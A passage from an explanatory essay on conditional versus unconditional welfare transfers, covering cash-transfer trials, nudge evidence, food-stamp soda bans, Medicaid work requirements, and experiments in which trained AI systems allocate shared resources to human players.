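*When the Money Runs Out* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2019) followed up the same young women. The effects of the unconditional cash on marriage and pregnancy had mostly disappeared within about two years of the last payment, although children born to recipients during the programme were taller for their age. The conditional cash had its most lasting effect on a separate group, who had already left school when the trial began. The offer brought many of them back, and they ended up with more education and fewer births. Nobody in that group received unconditional cash, so we can't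 tell how much of the gain came from the condition, but the result does show that a condition can bring people back to school as well as cut them off from support.

An allocator could combine the two designs by paying every girl $6 a month and adding $4 for attendance, much like the village rule that guarantees 60 units and adds 40 for clearing the irrigation channels. A girl who left school would keep most of her money. The Malawi trial didn't test this combination, and a $4 bonus would presumably keep fewer girls in class than a $10 one.

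### Which children does a condition reach?

In Burkina Faso, attaching conditions to cash payments mostly helped children whose parents might otherwise have kept them at home. Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga (2013), in *Cash Transfers and Child Schooling*, compared conditional and unconditional payments to families in rural villages. Both increased enrolment about equally among the children whom parents tend to favour for schooling, such as boys, older children and those who did well on tests. The conditional payments raised enrolment more among girls, younger children and weaker pupils.

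The condition can be justified without relying on paternalism, because it protects the child from her parents' choices. The parents receive the money, but the child benefits from the schooling. This argument is weaker in Malawi, where the girl received part of the money and was often old enough to have a say. But in both places, a child whose family fails the condition loses her share of the household's money, even if the decision wasn't hers.

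Most programmes don't compare conditional and unconditional payments in the same place, so reviewers have to compare different programmes. Baird, Ferreira and colleagues first did this in a 2013 review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They found 35 studies of cash transfers and schooling in developing countries. Conditional programmes raised the odds that a child was in school by 41% and unconditional ones by 23%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

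Sorting the programmes by how strictly officials enforced the conditions revealed a clearer pattern. The last column of the table converts the odds into attendance rates for a place where 80 in 100 children would attend school anyway.

| Type of programme | Increase in the odds of being in school | Children in school, if 80 in 100 would attend anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No schooling condition | 18% | 82 or 83 |
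| Some condition, but no monitoring or enforcement | 25% | 83 |
| Explicit condition, monitored and enforced | 60% | 86 or 87 |

Money with an enforced condition would bring roughly four more children in every hundred to school than money alone. Every kind of programme had at best a small effect on test scores, so some of the extra children may not have learned much.

Better schools could explain part of the gap in this comparison, because a government that can check the attendance of millions of children can probably also run decent schools. The Malawi trial avoids this problem because the same team ran both versions in the same district, and enforcement still raised attendance. But these averages don't show how many families missed a payment because they failed the condition, or how those families managed without it.

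### A label in Morocco, and another in Britain

The Moroccan programme that gave the labelled transfer its name also tested whether requiring school attendance would add to the label's effect. Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues worked with the education ministry in several hundred poor rural communities. In some, families with children of primary-school age received roughly $8 to $13 a month for each child, labelled as education support. In others, families received the same sum but lost a month's payment if the child missed school more than four times.

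The labelled money cut the dropout rate among enrolled children by about three-quarters over two years. Adding the attendance condition or paying mothers instead of fathers made almost no difference. An allocator that got results like these would have little reason to pay inspectors or to penalise a family whose child missed school through illness.

The most likely explanation is that the label changed what parents believed. Families signed up at the local school, and afterwards they thought more highly of education as an investment. They may have taken the money as a sign that the government believed in their schools. This is the encouraging version of the signal Bénabou and Tirole described, in which people take an offer to mean that the payer expects them to do well.

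But nobody in the trial received the money without the label, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the label from that of the cash. A British benefit for older people provides better evidence of the label's effect. In *Cash by Any Other Name?*, Beatty, Blow and colleagues (2014) studied the Winter Fuel Payment, which pensioners could spend on anything. They compared households just old enough to qualify with those just too young. On average, recipients spent 47% of the payment on fuel. They would have spent about 3% of an ordinary increase in income on it, so the name alone seems to account for the difference.

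Labels don't always work this well. Crosta, Karlan and colleagues combined 115 studies of unconditional cash in low- and middle-income countries, covering 72 programmes in 34 countries, and summarised the results for Ideas for India in 2025. Programmes that told families the money was for their children had larger effects on total consumption and on whether families had enough to eat, but not on school attendance or children's growth. Perhaps parents in most of these places already wanted to send their children to school, or perhaps a vague reference to children influences them less than an education grant that the headmaster hands out. An allocator shouldn't assume that calling the villagers' 100 units a "channel-upkeep grant" would lead them to clear channels.

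Almost nobody loses support under a labelled transfer, since there is no rule to break. An elderly couple who spent their fuel payment on a grandchild's birthday did not lose the payment. This is the strongest argument for trying a label before imposing a condition.

### What people do with money that has no conditions

In poorer countries, the 115 studies offer little support for the expectation that recipients will waste the money or stop working, an expectation that leads many people to support conditions. According to Ideas for India, unconditional cash increased household income, school enrolment, food security and psychological well-being. A monthly payment of typical size raised the share of people in the labour force by 4.6 percentage points. People also moved from wage jobs towards self-employment, probably because the money let them buy stock, tools or animals.

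The evidence from rich countries is less favourable. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reported on an American trial that Sam Altman helped to fund. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month and 2,000 others received $50 a month. The first group worked between one and two hours a week less than the second. Cash may allow a poor farmer to work more productively, while a tired American warehouse worker may use it mostly to take time off. Whether the reduction in work is a problem depends on whether we think people owe those hours to anyone else.

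An allocator can also influence how people use money through the payment schedule alone. Families who were still receiving monthly payments raised their monthly consumption by about $84 for every $100 paid per month. People who received a one-off grant were more inclined to invest, and afterwards had $22 more in assets for every $100 granted. Regular payments did more for food, well-being and schooling while they lasted. An allocator might therefore choose regular payments to help people eat better, or a single grant to encourage them to buy assets such as livestock. Under either schedule, people lose nothing if they use the money for something else.

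Most of these estimates cover no more than four years after the transfer, and the effects of one-off grants and finished programmes fade. Nearly all recipients also knew that the money would end or had reason to suspect it might. An allocator that supported people for life would therefore be relying on evidence about people who expected to need other income.

### How much do nudges change?

A label is a kind of nudge, and estimates of the average effect of nudges vary widely. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of all workers would join a savings plan unprompted, an effect of that size would raise the share to about two-thirds.

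Later that year, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Small studies with disappointing results were missing from the data, which suggested that nobody had published them. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated the average effect at 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise the share of workers in the savings plan from 50% to about 52%. Effects also varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

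*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids much of this guesswork and finds a small effect. It uses the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The records cover 126 trials and more than 23 million people, and include the nudges that failed. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to journals' preference for striking results from small trials, though the academics also tested somewhat different nudges. In villages of ten people, a 1.4-point increase would mean one person changing their behaviour in about every seven villages.

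Even defaults, usually found to be the most powerful kind of nudge, look weaker over longer periods. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed workers in nine American pension plans. Automatic enrolment raises saving sharply at first, but many workers withdraw their savings when they leave their jobs. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that automatic enrolment increased long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and that automatic yearly increases in contributions, as in the Save More Tomorrow plan, added 0.3%.

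We can't use these averages to predict what a labelled transfer will do, because it comes with money, while most nudges are letters, reminders or forms. But the averages do matter to the moral argument. If a typical nudge changes what one or two people in a hundred do, both the threat to autonomy and the benefit are smaller than critics and supporters expect. An effect that small can still make a cheap letter worth sending to a million people.

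An AI allocator could easily repeat the journals' mistake. Suppose it tries 200 wordings of a message about the channels, each in a different village, and adopts the one that brought out the most people. Even if no wording had any effect, one would look impressive by luck. The allocator would need to test the winner again in new villages before concluding that it worked, and it should keep a record of the other 199.

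### Ten states stop food stamps from buying soda

Between January and April 2026, ten American states stopped people from buying soda with food stamps. Frisvold and Lozano Rojas studied the effect using records from households that share their paper or electronic receipts with a rewards app. They analysed 5,073 households that had reported receiving food stamps in the second half of 2025, including 1,151 in the ten states.

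Soda purchases were falling across the country, so the researchers compared the change in those states with the change elsewhere. From 2025 to 2026, the average household in the ten states went from 185 ounces of soda a month to 158, a drop of 27. In the other states it went from 180 ounces to 169, a drop of 11. The gap of 16 ounces understates the effect, because some states didn't start their bans until April, so the 2026 average includes purchases made before the bans. After allowing for each state's start date, Frisvold and Lozano Rojas estimated a fall of about 24 ounces a month, or two cans, which is 13% of what these households used to buy.

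The standard model of restricted transfers predicts that households that can pay for soda with their own money will buy as much as before. To test this, the researchers ranked households by how much they spent on unrestricted food and drink compared with the average benefit for a family of their size. The top quarter, who could most easily have switched to cash, bought 40 ounces less soda a month, a fall of 18.5%. The bottom quarter bought about 12 ounces less, which could have been chance.

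Allcott and colleagues studied the same bans with a larger sample of 15,261 households and a different set of receipts, which recorded how people paid. They found that purchases of the excluded drinks fell by 12.4% overall. Purchases on food-stamp receipts fell by 44%, while purchases on other receipts rose by only 3%, so people didn't replace most of the lost purchases with cash purchases. The overall fall was larger than many experts expected. Of 336 researchers the team questioned before releasing its results, 29% had predicted no effect, and about half had predicted a fall of 5% or less.

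The two studies differ on which households changed most. Allcott and colleagues found a fall of 17% among households that bought a large share of their groceries with food stamps, and only 7% among the rest. That fits mental accounting, since a ban on part of the food-stamp budget matters more when that budget is large. But in Frisvold and Lozano Rojas's study, the 18.5% fall was among the quarter of households that spent the most on food relative to their likely benefit, so food stamps probably covered a small share of their groceries. Allcott and colleagues could see how people paid, whereas Frisvold and Lozano Rojas had to estimate each household's benefit from the size of the household. Their top quarter also included only about 290 households in states with bans. The 18.5% figure is therefore much less certain than the fall of 12% or 13%, which looks solid.

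Neither study shows that anybody became healthier. Frisvold and Lozano Rojas could follow all ten states for only two months after the bans began, and they measured purchases, not what people drank or weighed. Nearly a quarter of the soda items in their data had no recorded size, so they assumed the most common size, 12 ounces. In states that banned soda but allowed other sweet drinks, Allcott and colleagues found that people replaced up to 39% of the lost calories with fruit drinks, sports drinks and similar products. They predict that a national ban on all sugary drinks would lead the average adult recipient to lose about a quarter of a pound, and would cut the ten-year risk of developing diabetes by 2.5%. These predictions come from a model, and many of the estimates it uses don't come from experiments.

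The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle has long supported barring people from buying soda with food stamps, but she finds the states' present bans punitive because they came alongside other measures that reduced the number of people on food stamps. In *SNAP waivers are associated with short-term decreases in soda purchases*, Nestle (2026) also writes that she wanted the government to require rigorous evaluations of the bans, including how recipients felt about them and coped with them.

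### Feeling judged at the till

Allcott and colleagues asked recipients how they felt, in December 2025 and again in July 2026. Compared with recipients elsewhere, those in the states with bans became more likely to feel judged when they paid with food stamps (an increase of 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 5) and to say that their state's rules were disrespectful (0.16 points) and took away their freedom (0.22 points). These average changes are small, and people in these states had started out feeling judged only "rarely". But the bans affected everybody who used the card, including people who never drank soda.

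To test what lay behind those answers, half the respondents were shown a description of the bans at the start of the questionnaire and half at the end. Reading about the bans first roughly doubled their effect on whether people thought the rules disrespectful or a loss of freedom. This suggests that the bans were the cause, but also that some people weren't thinking about them until they were reminded. The bans didn't change how dangerous people thought soda was, so they don't seem to have worked by teaching people about health.

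In another version of the paper, Allcott and colleagues asked people what avoiding the stigma would be worth to them, and estimated that the stigma of a national ban would cost recipients $430 million to $660 million a year. In their model, recipients would gain $340 million from drinking less soda, because many people say they drink more than they should. Recipients would therefore lose $90 million to $320 million overall, or roughly $2 to $8 for each of the about 40 million people on food stamps. Governments would save $800 million a year on health care, so society as a whole would still gain.

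If these estimates are right, the ban leaves the people it is supposed to help worse off, which defeats the paternalistic argument for it but not the argument that it protects taxpayers. Defenders of the ban usually make both arguments together, but an allocator that had to give a reason for each rule could honestly give only the taxpayer argument. The dollar figures are not very reliable, though, because few people have practice putting a price on brief embarrassment in a supermarket.

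The argument about taxpayers holds only if, as with the tavern charge, other people who cause the same cost face the same rule. In the purchase data, households on food stamps bought about 9.6 ounces of sweetened drinks per person per day, and other households bought 6.9. Many people in those other households also rely on public health insurance, especially in old age. A tax on sugary drinks would charge everyone for the same harm. A ban that applies only to food stamps puts the burden of protecting public money from the effects of soda on poor people alone.

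The soda bans don't take food stamps away from people who drink soda, unlike the Malawian condition, which cut off payments to girls who dropped out of school. Some people may still have left the programme because of the bans. Frisvold and Lozano Rojas estimate that the bans reduced the number of households on food stamps by 0.8%, or about 3,400 in each state, while Allcott and colleagues found no clear evidence of extra departures. If the first estimate is right, the bans led those households to give up help with all their food.

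People on food stamps sued over the bans in five states, including three where the bans had already begun. *Food-Assistance Restrictions Can Curb Soda Purchases* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked all five bans in June. The court ruled on procedure, not on whether the bans were wise. People who receive resources from an AI allocator would need at least this much power to challenge a rule that embarrassed them for a small public benefit.

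### Losing health insurance in Arkansas

Conditions on health insurance have done far more damage. In June 2018, Arkansas became the first American state to take people off Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, for not working. The rule applied at first to adults aged 30 to 49, who had to spend 80 hours a month on work, study, volunteering or a similar activity, and report it to the state. Anyone who failed to do so for three months lost their insurance for the rest of the year.

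About 18,000 people, roughly a quarter of those subject to Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement, lost coverage before the end of 2018. A federal judge stopped the requirement in March 2019. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019) compared survey responses from people in Arkansas with those from people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. The uninsured share of the target age group in Arkansas rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018. The paper found no significant change in employment.

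The rule was unlikely to increase employment, because more than 95% of the people it targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many people lost coverage because of the paperwork. A third of those subject to the rule had heard nothing about it. For the first several months, people could report their hours only through a website that closed at nine every night, and many poor households in the state had no internet connection.

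If 95 in 100 people satisfied the rule and about 25 in 100 lost their insurance, then at least 20 of those 25 lost it despite satisfying the rule. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different sources, but no plausible adjustment would change the overall result. The state meant to push idle people into work, but most of the people it removed were workers, carers and sick people who hadn't filled in a form.

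Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020) followed up on the consequences of these mistakes in *Medicaid Work Requirements in Arkansas*. Among people in the age group who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, half had serious trouble with medical debt, and 64% had put off taking medicines because of the cost. Employment still hadn't risen after 18 months. Most of the lost coverage returned after the judge ended the rule.

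Arkansas might have run its rule badly, but food stamps provide further evidence because they have had a work requirement for much longer. In *Employed in a SNAP?*, Gray, Leive and colleagues (2023) used records from Virginia, where the requirement stopped applying to childless adults at 50. They compared people just under and just over that age, and estimated that the requirement cut participation among those subject to it by 53%. They found no effect on employment. Homeless people were especially likely to lose their food stamps, so the requirement tended to exclude those who most needed free food.

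### A national work requirement

Congress has now written a similar condition into national law. In states that have opened Medicaid to more adults, those adults must work or volunteer for 80 hours a month or be in school at least half-time, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026). States were due to begin enforcing the condition on 1 January 2027.

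In November 2026 the government gave states an optional six-month grace period. Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, reports that states may use the time until 30 June 2027 to test and improve their systems. They still have to check whether people meet the requirement, but they needn't refuse or remove anyone who fails to prove it. KFF, a health research organisation, points out in *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) that the delay will temporarily protect many people who would otherwise have lost insurance because they couldn't navigate the rules, the same kind of failure as in Arkansas.

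*4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026) reports that by 20 November four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use the delay. Recipients therefore face different dates depending on where they live. In *States struggle to impose new Medicaid work rules* (2026), the outlet News From The States describes states still struggling to keep people enrolled. Nobody yet knows how many people will lose insurance or find work. The experience of Arkansas and Virginia suggests that many more will lose insurance than find work, though the national rule covers a different mix of people, and better systems could reduce the mistakes.

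The grace period could also produce useful evidence. For six months, states that delay will know who would have failed the check but will not yet have removed them. They could telephone a random thousand of those people to find out how many were actually working, caring for someone or ill. An allocator should do the same before it enforces any condition, so that it learns who would lose support while there is still time to change the rule.

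An AI system could do much of the checking. It could read payroll records, help people with the form at any hour, and notice when someone who hasn't reported her hours is in hospital. But Arkansas already used its own records to excuse most people from reporting, and the people it wrongly removed were largely those whose circumstances didn't appear in those records. Someone who does odd jobs for cash, for example, leaves few records anywhere. An allocator could apply the rule more accurately by monitoring people more closely, but everyone would then lose some privacy.

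Suppose the allocator checks 100 people, 95 of whom already meet the condition. If it wrongly fails one in five of those 95, it removes 19 people who met the condition in order to put pressure on the five who didn't. If it cuts its error rate to one in fifty, it still wrongly removes about two. Removing those two might be worth it if the five then found jobs, but researchers detected no rise in employment in Arkansas or Virginia. The allocator could avoid most of the harm by continuing to pay anyone whose case was unclear, and by stopping payment only after a person had spoken to the recipient. It would then be putting a lot of effort into five people, some of whom may have reasons for not working that the rule's writers didn't anticipate.

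## Experiments in which an AI distributes resources to people

People wrote the conditions in all the programmes described so far, even where software checked whether they were met. Only a few experiments have let an AI choose the terms. The most informative is a common-pool game that Koster and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind with 4,952 people recruited online in Britain and the United States. They tested whether an AI could distribute a shared stock so that players kept refilling it.

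### A field of 200 flowers

Four players share a field of 200 flowers. In each round a "manager", which is either a fixed rule or an AI, gives each player some flowers or none. Players can keep any of their flowers as coins and return the rest to the field, where each returned flower becomes 1.4. The field never holds more than 200 flowers, and once it is empty it stays empty. In most of the experiments a game lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know this in advance.

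To keep the field full, the players have to return about 71% of what they get. If the manager gives out 50 flowers each, everyone can then keep about 14 every round. If one player keeps everything while the other three still return 71%, and the manager still gives equal shares, the field shrinks by a quarter each round. The free rider gets 50 coins, then 37.5, then 28, while each of the others gets 14, then 11, then 8. He earns far more than they do in every round, but his total can never exceed 200 coins. If everybody had returned 71%, he would have made about 570 over 40 rounds.

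Real players can deplete the field much faster. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, a 2024 preprint by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, reproduces a results screen from a first round in which four players each received 50 flowers. Two returned nothing, one returned 14 and the other 28. The 42 returned flowers grew to 58.8, so the field lost more than two-thirds of its flowers in one round.

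### Equal shares, proportional shares and mixtures

The hand-written rules in the study all come from one formula, the same one that set the village grants from last month's hours of clearing:

share = w × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (own last return ÷ everyone's last returns)

As before, w is the part of the money that the manager pays regardless of how the players behave. Suppose the pool holds 120 and the players' last returns were 12, 6, 6 and 0.

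| Rule | Returned 12 | Returned 6 | Returned 6 | Returned 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal (w = 1) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 45 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each player who returned 6 gets 30 under every rule because 6 is a quarter of the total returned. The formula uses only the proportions returned. In an actual game, these rules pay out the whole pool every round, so the players would have to return about 86 flowers in total, not 24, for the pool to hold 120.

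Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing once is out for good, because he never again has anything to return.

### Training an AI on imitation players

An AI that learns by trial and error needs far more games than anyone could run with live players, so Koster and colleagues built artificial players. They recorded 537 games in which real people played under various managers, including a random one, mixtures with different values of w, and an early AI prototype. They then trained neural networks to predict how much a person would return, given the offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool. The networks had a memory, so their predictions could depend on what had happened earlier in the game.

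Next, the researchers put an AI in the manager's place and had it play with these simulated people. It could give each player any fraction of the pool and hold some back. They used reinforcement learning, a training method, to adjust the AI 500,000 times to raise the players' total takings over 40 rounds. They then tested the trained AI on new groups of real people.

The simulated players behaved very much like the real ones, even under a rule that the researchers invented after training them. Designers of an allocator can therefore use simulated villagers to catch a bad rule before it reaches real ones. But each player in the game chose only one number per round. Simulating a villager who can also move away, lie about her hours or organise a protest would be much harder.

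### Which games survived

In the first experiment, 40 groups of four played under each manager.

| Manager | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | What the players took home | Inequality of takings (Gini) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 2 of 40 | 2 | The least | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 12 of 40 | 12 | Little | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 24 of 40 | 0 | The most of the three fixed rules | Just under 0.4 |
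| AI | 26 of 40 | About 14 | About 150% more than under the proportional rule | Just over 0.2 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everybody gets the same amount and rises towards 1 as one person gets more of the total. Four players who finish with 0, 20, 30 and 50 coins have a Gini of 0.4, while four who finish with 10, 25, 25 and 40 have a Gini of 0.22. The low figures for the equal and mixed rules aren't impressive, because most of those groups ran out of flowers early and everybody was equally poor.

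Unconditional equal shares did very badly. The mixed rule comes closest in the experiment to an unconditional floor, because it gives out half the pool in equal shares whatever players do, and 28 of its 40 games still collapsed. Fewer games collapsed under the proportional rule, but only because it drove players out until those who remained had little reason to free-ride. None of its surviving games kept all four players to the end.

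The AI's advantage is smaller if we only count the games and players that lasted. It kept two more games going than the proportional rule did, and finished about two more games with everyone active than the mixed rule did. It stands out because it did both at once and its players took home much more. Among the games that lasted to the end, higher total takings went with less inequality under the AI but more inequality under the proportional rule.

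### Short exclusions

The AI cut players off often but briefly. When someone returned nothing, it typically withheld flowers for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally as the pool filled up. Koster and colleagues confirmed this with simulated players by giving the AI false figures for the size of the pool, which changed its offers accordingly.

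The researchers think that the generous offers coaxed players back into contributing. They point out that the AI's offers were linked more closely to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned before. Since the offer comes first, it may have prompted the return. But the AI may also have become good at recognising players who were about to return a lot, and the correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. An allocator should be generous to the idle villager if generosity changes people's behaviour, but that generosity would be wasted if the AI mostly picked out people who were already willing.

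An exclusion of five rounds lasts a few minutes in the game. If a round were a month, a landless villager would go five months without income, and a generous grant in the sixth wouldn't feed her in the meantime. Players in the game don't go hungry, so the AI had no reason to avoid such exclusions. Koster and colleagues didn't test an AI that had to guarantee every player a minimum in every round, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit would remain under such a guarantee.

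### The rule that players preferred

The trained AI is hard to explain, even for the people who built it. Koster and colleagues looked for a simple rule that would do roughly the same thing, and found one by letting w depend on the size of the pool:

w = (pool ÷ 200)²²

The power of 22 makes the rule distribute resources almost strictly by contribution until the field is nearly full, and then switch quickly to equal shares.

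| Pool | w | Share for a player who last returned nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 120 | 0.00001 | Almost zero |

Players can return only whole flowers, so a player offered less than one flower can't contribute. Under this rule, someone who has returned nothing can't start contributing again until the pool passes about 169. The researchers tried many other powers on their simulated players and found that rules that became generous too early brought players back with shares too small to be useful to them.

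In a second experiment, the simple rule and the AI both produced higher takings than the proportional rule, with no clear difference between the two. The simple rule produced the least inequality of the three. The researchers then trained a new AI on 990 games and compared it with the simple rule, testing each with 80 groups. The new AI earned its players slightly more in total but, unsurprisingly, divided the takings less equally, since its objective counted only the total.

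Players rated the manager they had played with on statements such as "The manager's policy was fair". They clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were keener to play with it again. This fits the case that *Free to Optimize* makes for rules people can plan around, but the two groups had received different explanations. Players under the simple rule had read that the manager would give flowers to nearly everyone when the field was full and favour those who returned the most when it wasn't. Players under the AI had read only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible, so the ratings may reflect the explanations as much as the rule.

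The two are hard to separate in practice, because an allocator can explain a rule properly only if the rule is simple enough. In this game, a simple rule did only slightly worse than a more complex one. A village council could use an AI to discover a rule like this one, read it, argue about the power of 22, and then decide whether to adopt it. Koster and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which machine learning informs human policymakers rather than replacing them.

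They also checked whether the AI's success depended on players being new to the game. Groups played three games in a row. Takings grew from the first game to the third under the AI but fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had been told that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer.

### Forty pence and an agreed goal

This is good evidence that an allocator can protect a shared stock by steering the people who draw on it. This kind of steering is also the easiest to defend, since even a neutral distributor may take into account how one person's conduct harms the others. But several features of the game make the AI's job practically and morally easier than it would be in the village.

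Each coin was worth 0.8 pence, so a player who missed a full equal share of 50 flowers lost at most 40 pence. Everyone had agreed to take part and could close the browser. The players had also come to earn money, which was the AI's goal for them too. The villagers agree that the channels should be clear, but may disagree about how much of their time that is worth.

The AI also had perfect records of what each player had returned, and any player with flowers could return them. Arkansas took insurance away from people who were working but hadn't filled in a form. An allocator that excluded villagers for months at a time based on its records would make similar mistakes, such as treating a villager with a bad back as a free rider.

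The players couldn't talk to one another, vote, or make agreements. Koster and colleagues deliberately left these out to test what an allocator could do without them, and they cite many earlier experiments in which people who could communicate or exclude free riders cooperated. Ten neighbours who meet every day might draw up a rota and not need the AI, so the results are more relevant to an allocator that serves millions of strangers.

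The field also grows only when players return something. In an economy where machines do nearly all the work, the stock might refill whatever people did, and an allocator could not then cite a shortage as its reason for cutting anyone off.

The experiment doesn't address the gambler's case, because players couldn't harm themselves with their coins and the AI had no information about what they did with the coins after the game. The AI learned to discipline players who ran down the shared stock, but it never had to judge how anyone lived.

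### An AI trained to win votes

In an earlier experiment, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI to design the rule that most players would vote for, rather than one that maximised total takings. The players had no stock to preserve from one round to the next. In each group of four, one player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same smaller number or, in some groups, also 10. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the players.

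The researchers compared the AI with three familiar principles. Suppose the players have 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and put in 5, 4, 2 and 0. The 11 coins grow to 17.6.

| How the rule divides the fund | Has 10, puts in 5 | Has 4, puts in 4 | Has 4, puts in 2 | Has 4, puts in 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| By the fraction of their own coins that players put in | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0 |

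The last rule measures people's contributions against what they could have given, much as Stuart White would ask less of people who can do less. Its weakness is that the richest player gets back less than she contributes, which gives her a reason to stop.

The AI settled on a rule close to this last one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. After playing ten rounds under each of two rules, people voted on which to use for a final set of paid rounds. The AI's rule won 66% of votes against equal division, 61% against division by coins put in, and 54.5% against division by fraction. It had no reliable advantage over division by fraction when the starting coins were most unequal.

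The AI also won more votes than human distributors. The researchers trained 61 former players as distributors for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. When 244 new players tried both, 62% voted for the AI. The human distributors had given too little weight to what people contributed, and they under-rewarded poorer players who gave a large share of what they had. The players didn't know which distributor was human, so the result shows which rule they preferred but not whether they would accept the AI's rule if they knew it came from a machine.

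These votes are better evidence of consent than anything in the common-pool game, because people cast them after living under both rules and then had to play on with the result. They chose a rule that penalises free riders over one that doesn't. But this is limited evidence of moral approval, because Koster and colleagues found that votes depended mostly on how much each rule had paid the voter, relative to the coins he or she started with. The three poorer players could also outvote the richer one every time, and the researchers acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They say they aren't proposing government by AI, and regard the method as a way to develop policies that elected people would then have to put into practice.

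The study also suggests that such an AI can do worse if it learns from an inaccurate picture of people. The researchers trained a second version on simulated players who cared only about maximising their own earnings. When players started with unequal coins, that version paid out mainly to the three poorer players and gave little to the richest. When real people played, the richest soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost, including the poorer players. Overall, 57% of voters preferred the version trained on imitations of real people.

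### When the players are simulated too

Much other research in this field is never tested on real people. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on both DeepMind experiments, review it in *Deep mechanism design*. One project they discuss, the "AI Economist", set taxes for simulated workers who gathered wood and stone and built houses. Its objective combined productivity with equality. It set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% on low incomes, which no government is likely to adopt. The simulated workers learned to shift income from one tax year to another.

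In another project, an AI could reward or penalise simulated players in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by letting the other down. The AI began by rewarding cooperation. As cooperation spread, the rewards became expensive, and it switched to penalising players who didn't cooperate. An allocator with a fixed budget would have the same reason to switch. If nine villagers out of ten already clear the channels, fining the tenth is cheaper than paying the nine, though the villagers might feel differently about the two arrangements.

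Tacchetti and colleagues also describe a circular problem. To find a good rule, an AI needs to know how people would behave under it, but the data come from people living under worse rules. One solution is to train an AI on real players, test its rule on new ones, and train it again. In one study, it took about seven cycles to produce a rule that beat strong human-designed alternatives.

People may also behave strategically if they know that an AI is learning from them. If the villagers hear that this spring's records will determine next year's bonus, they have a good reason to leave the channels blocked until the allocator concludes that they will clear them only for a large bonus. The review describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, and reports that its practitioners don't consider AI-designed rules ready for real use, especially for redistributing wealth.

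The newest extension of the common-pool game, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026), also uses only simulated players. It replaces the single pool with many small ones, and each of 50 individuals in a network shares several pools with neighbours. Each individual chooses whether to contribute and tends to copy neighbours who are doing better. Equal shares again led to collapse. Proportional shares kept about half the population contributing but produced a very high Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In one common type of network, an AI allocator got nearly everyone to contribute, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

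That result is only partly independent support for the DeepMind results. The AI in this study learned successfully only when it began by imitating a set of hand-written rules that included the earlier rule, in which w depends on the size of the pool. Seven of eight training runs succeeded with that rule in the set, and none succeeded with only the equal and proportional rules.

Oin and colleagues also distilled their AI into simpler rules, one of which took account of how rich a neighbourhood was and how many neighbours a person had. On new networks, and over much longer periods than the AI had trained for, the AI's results deteriorated in two of the four types of network, while this rule's results held up in all four. Robustness is therefore a reason to use a readable rule, in addition to players' preference for one.

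The two studies seem to conflict on one point. The DeepMind rule is strictest when the pool is low. In the network study, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the allocator shared most equally in the poorest neighbourhoods. Equal shares had a weight of about 40% there and at most 12% elsewhere. The studies measure scarcity differently, one by the size of the common pool and the other by what people own, but the more important difference is probably in the simulated individuals. Those whose holdings fall below a certain level can't contribute at all, so the allocator has to keep them above it to get contributions from them. An allocator facing an empty pool would therefore need to determine whether people had stopped contributing because they didn't want to or because they couldn't, since strictness may help in the first case but makes the shortage worse in the second.

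### Language models as allocators

All these AIs were small systems built for one game. A real allocator would more likely run on a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 such models as allocators.

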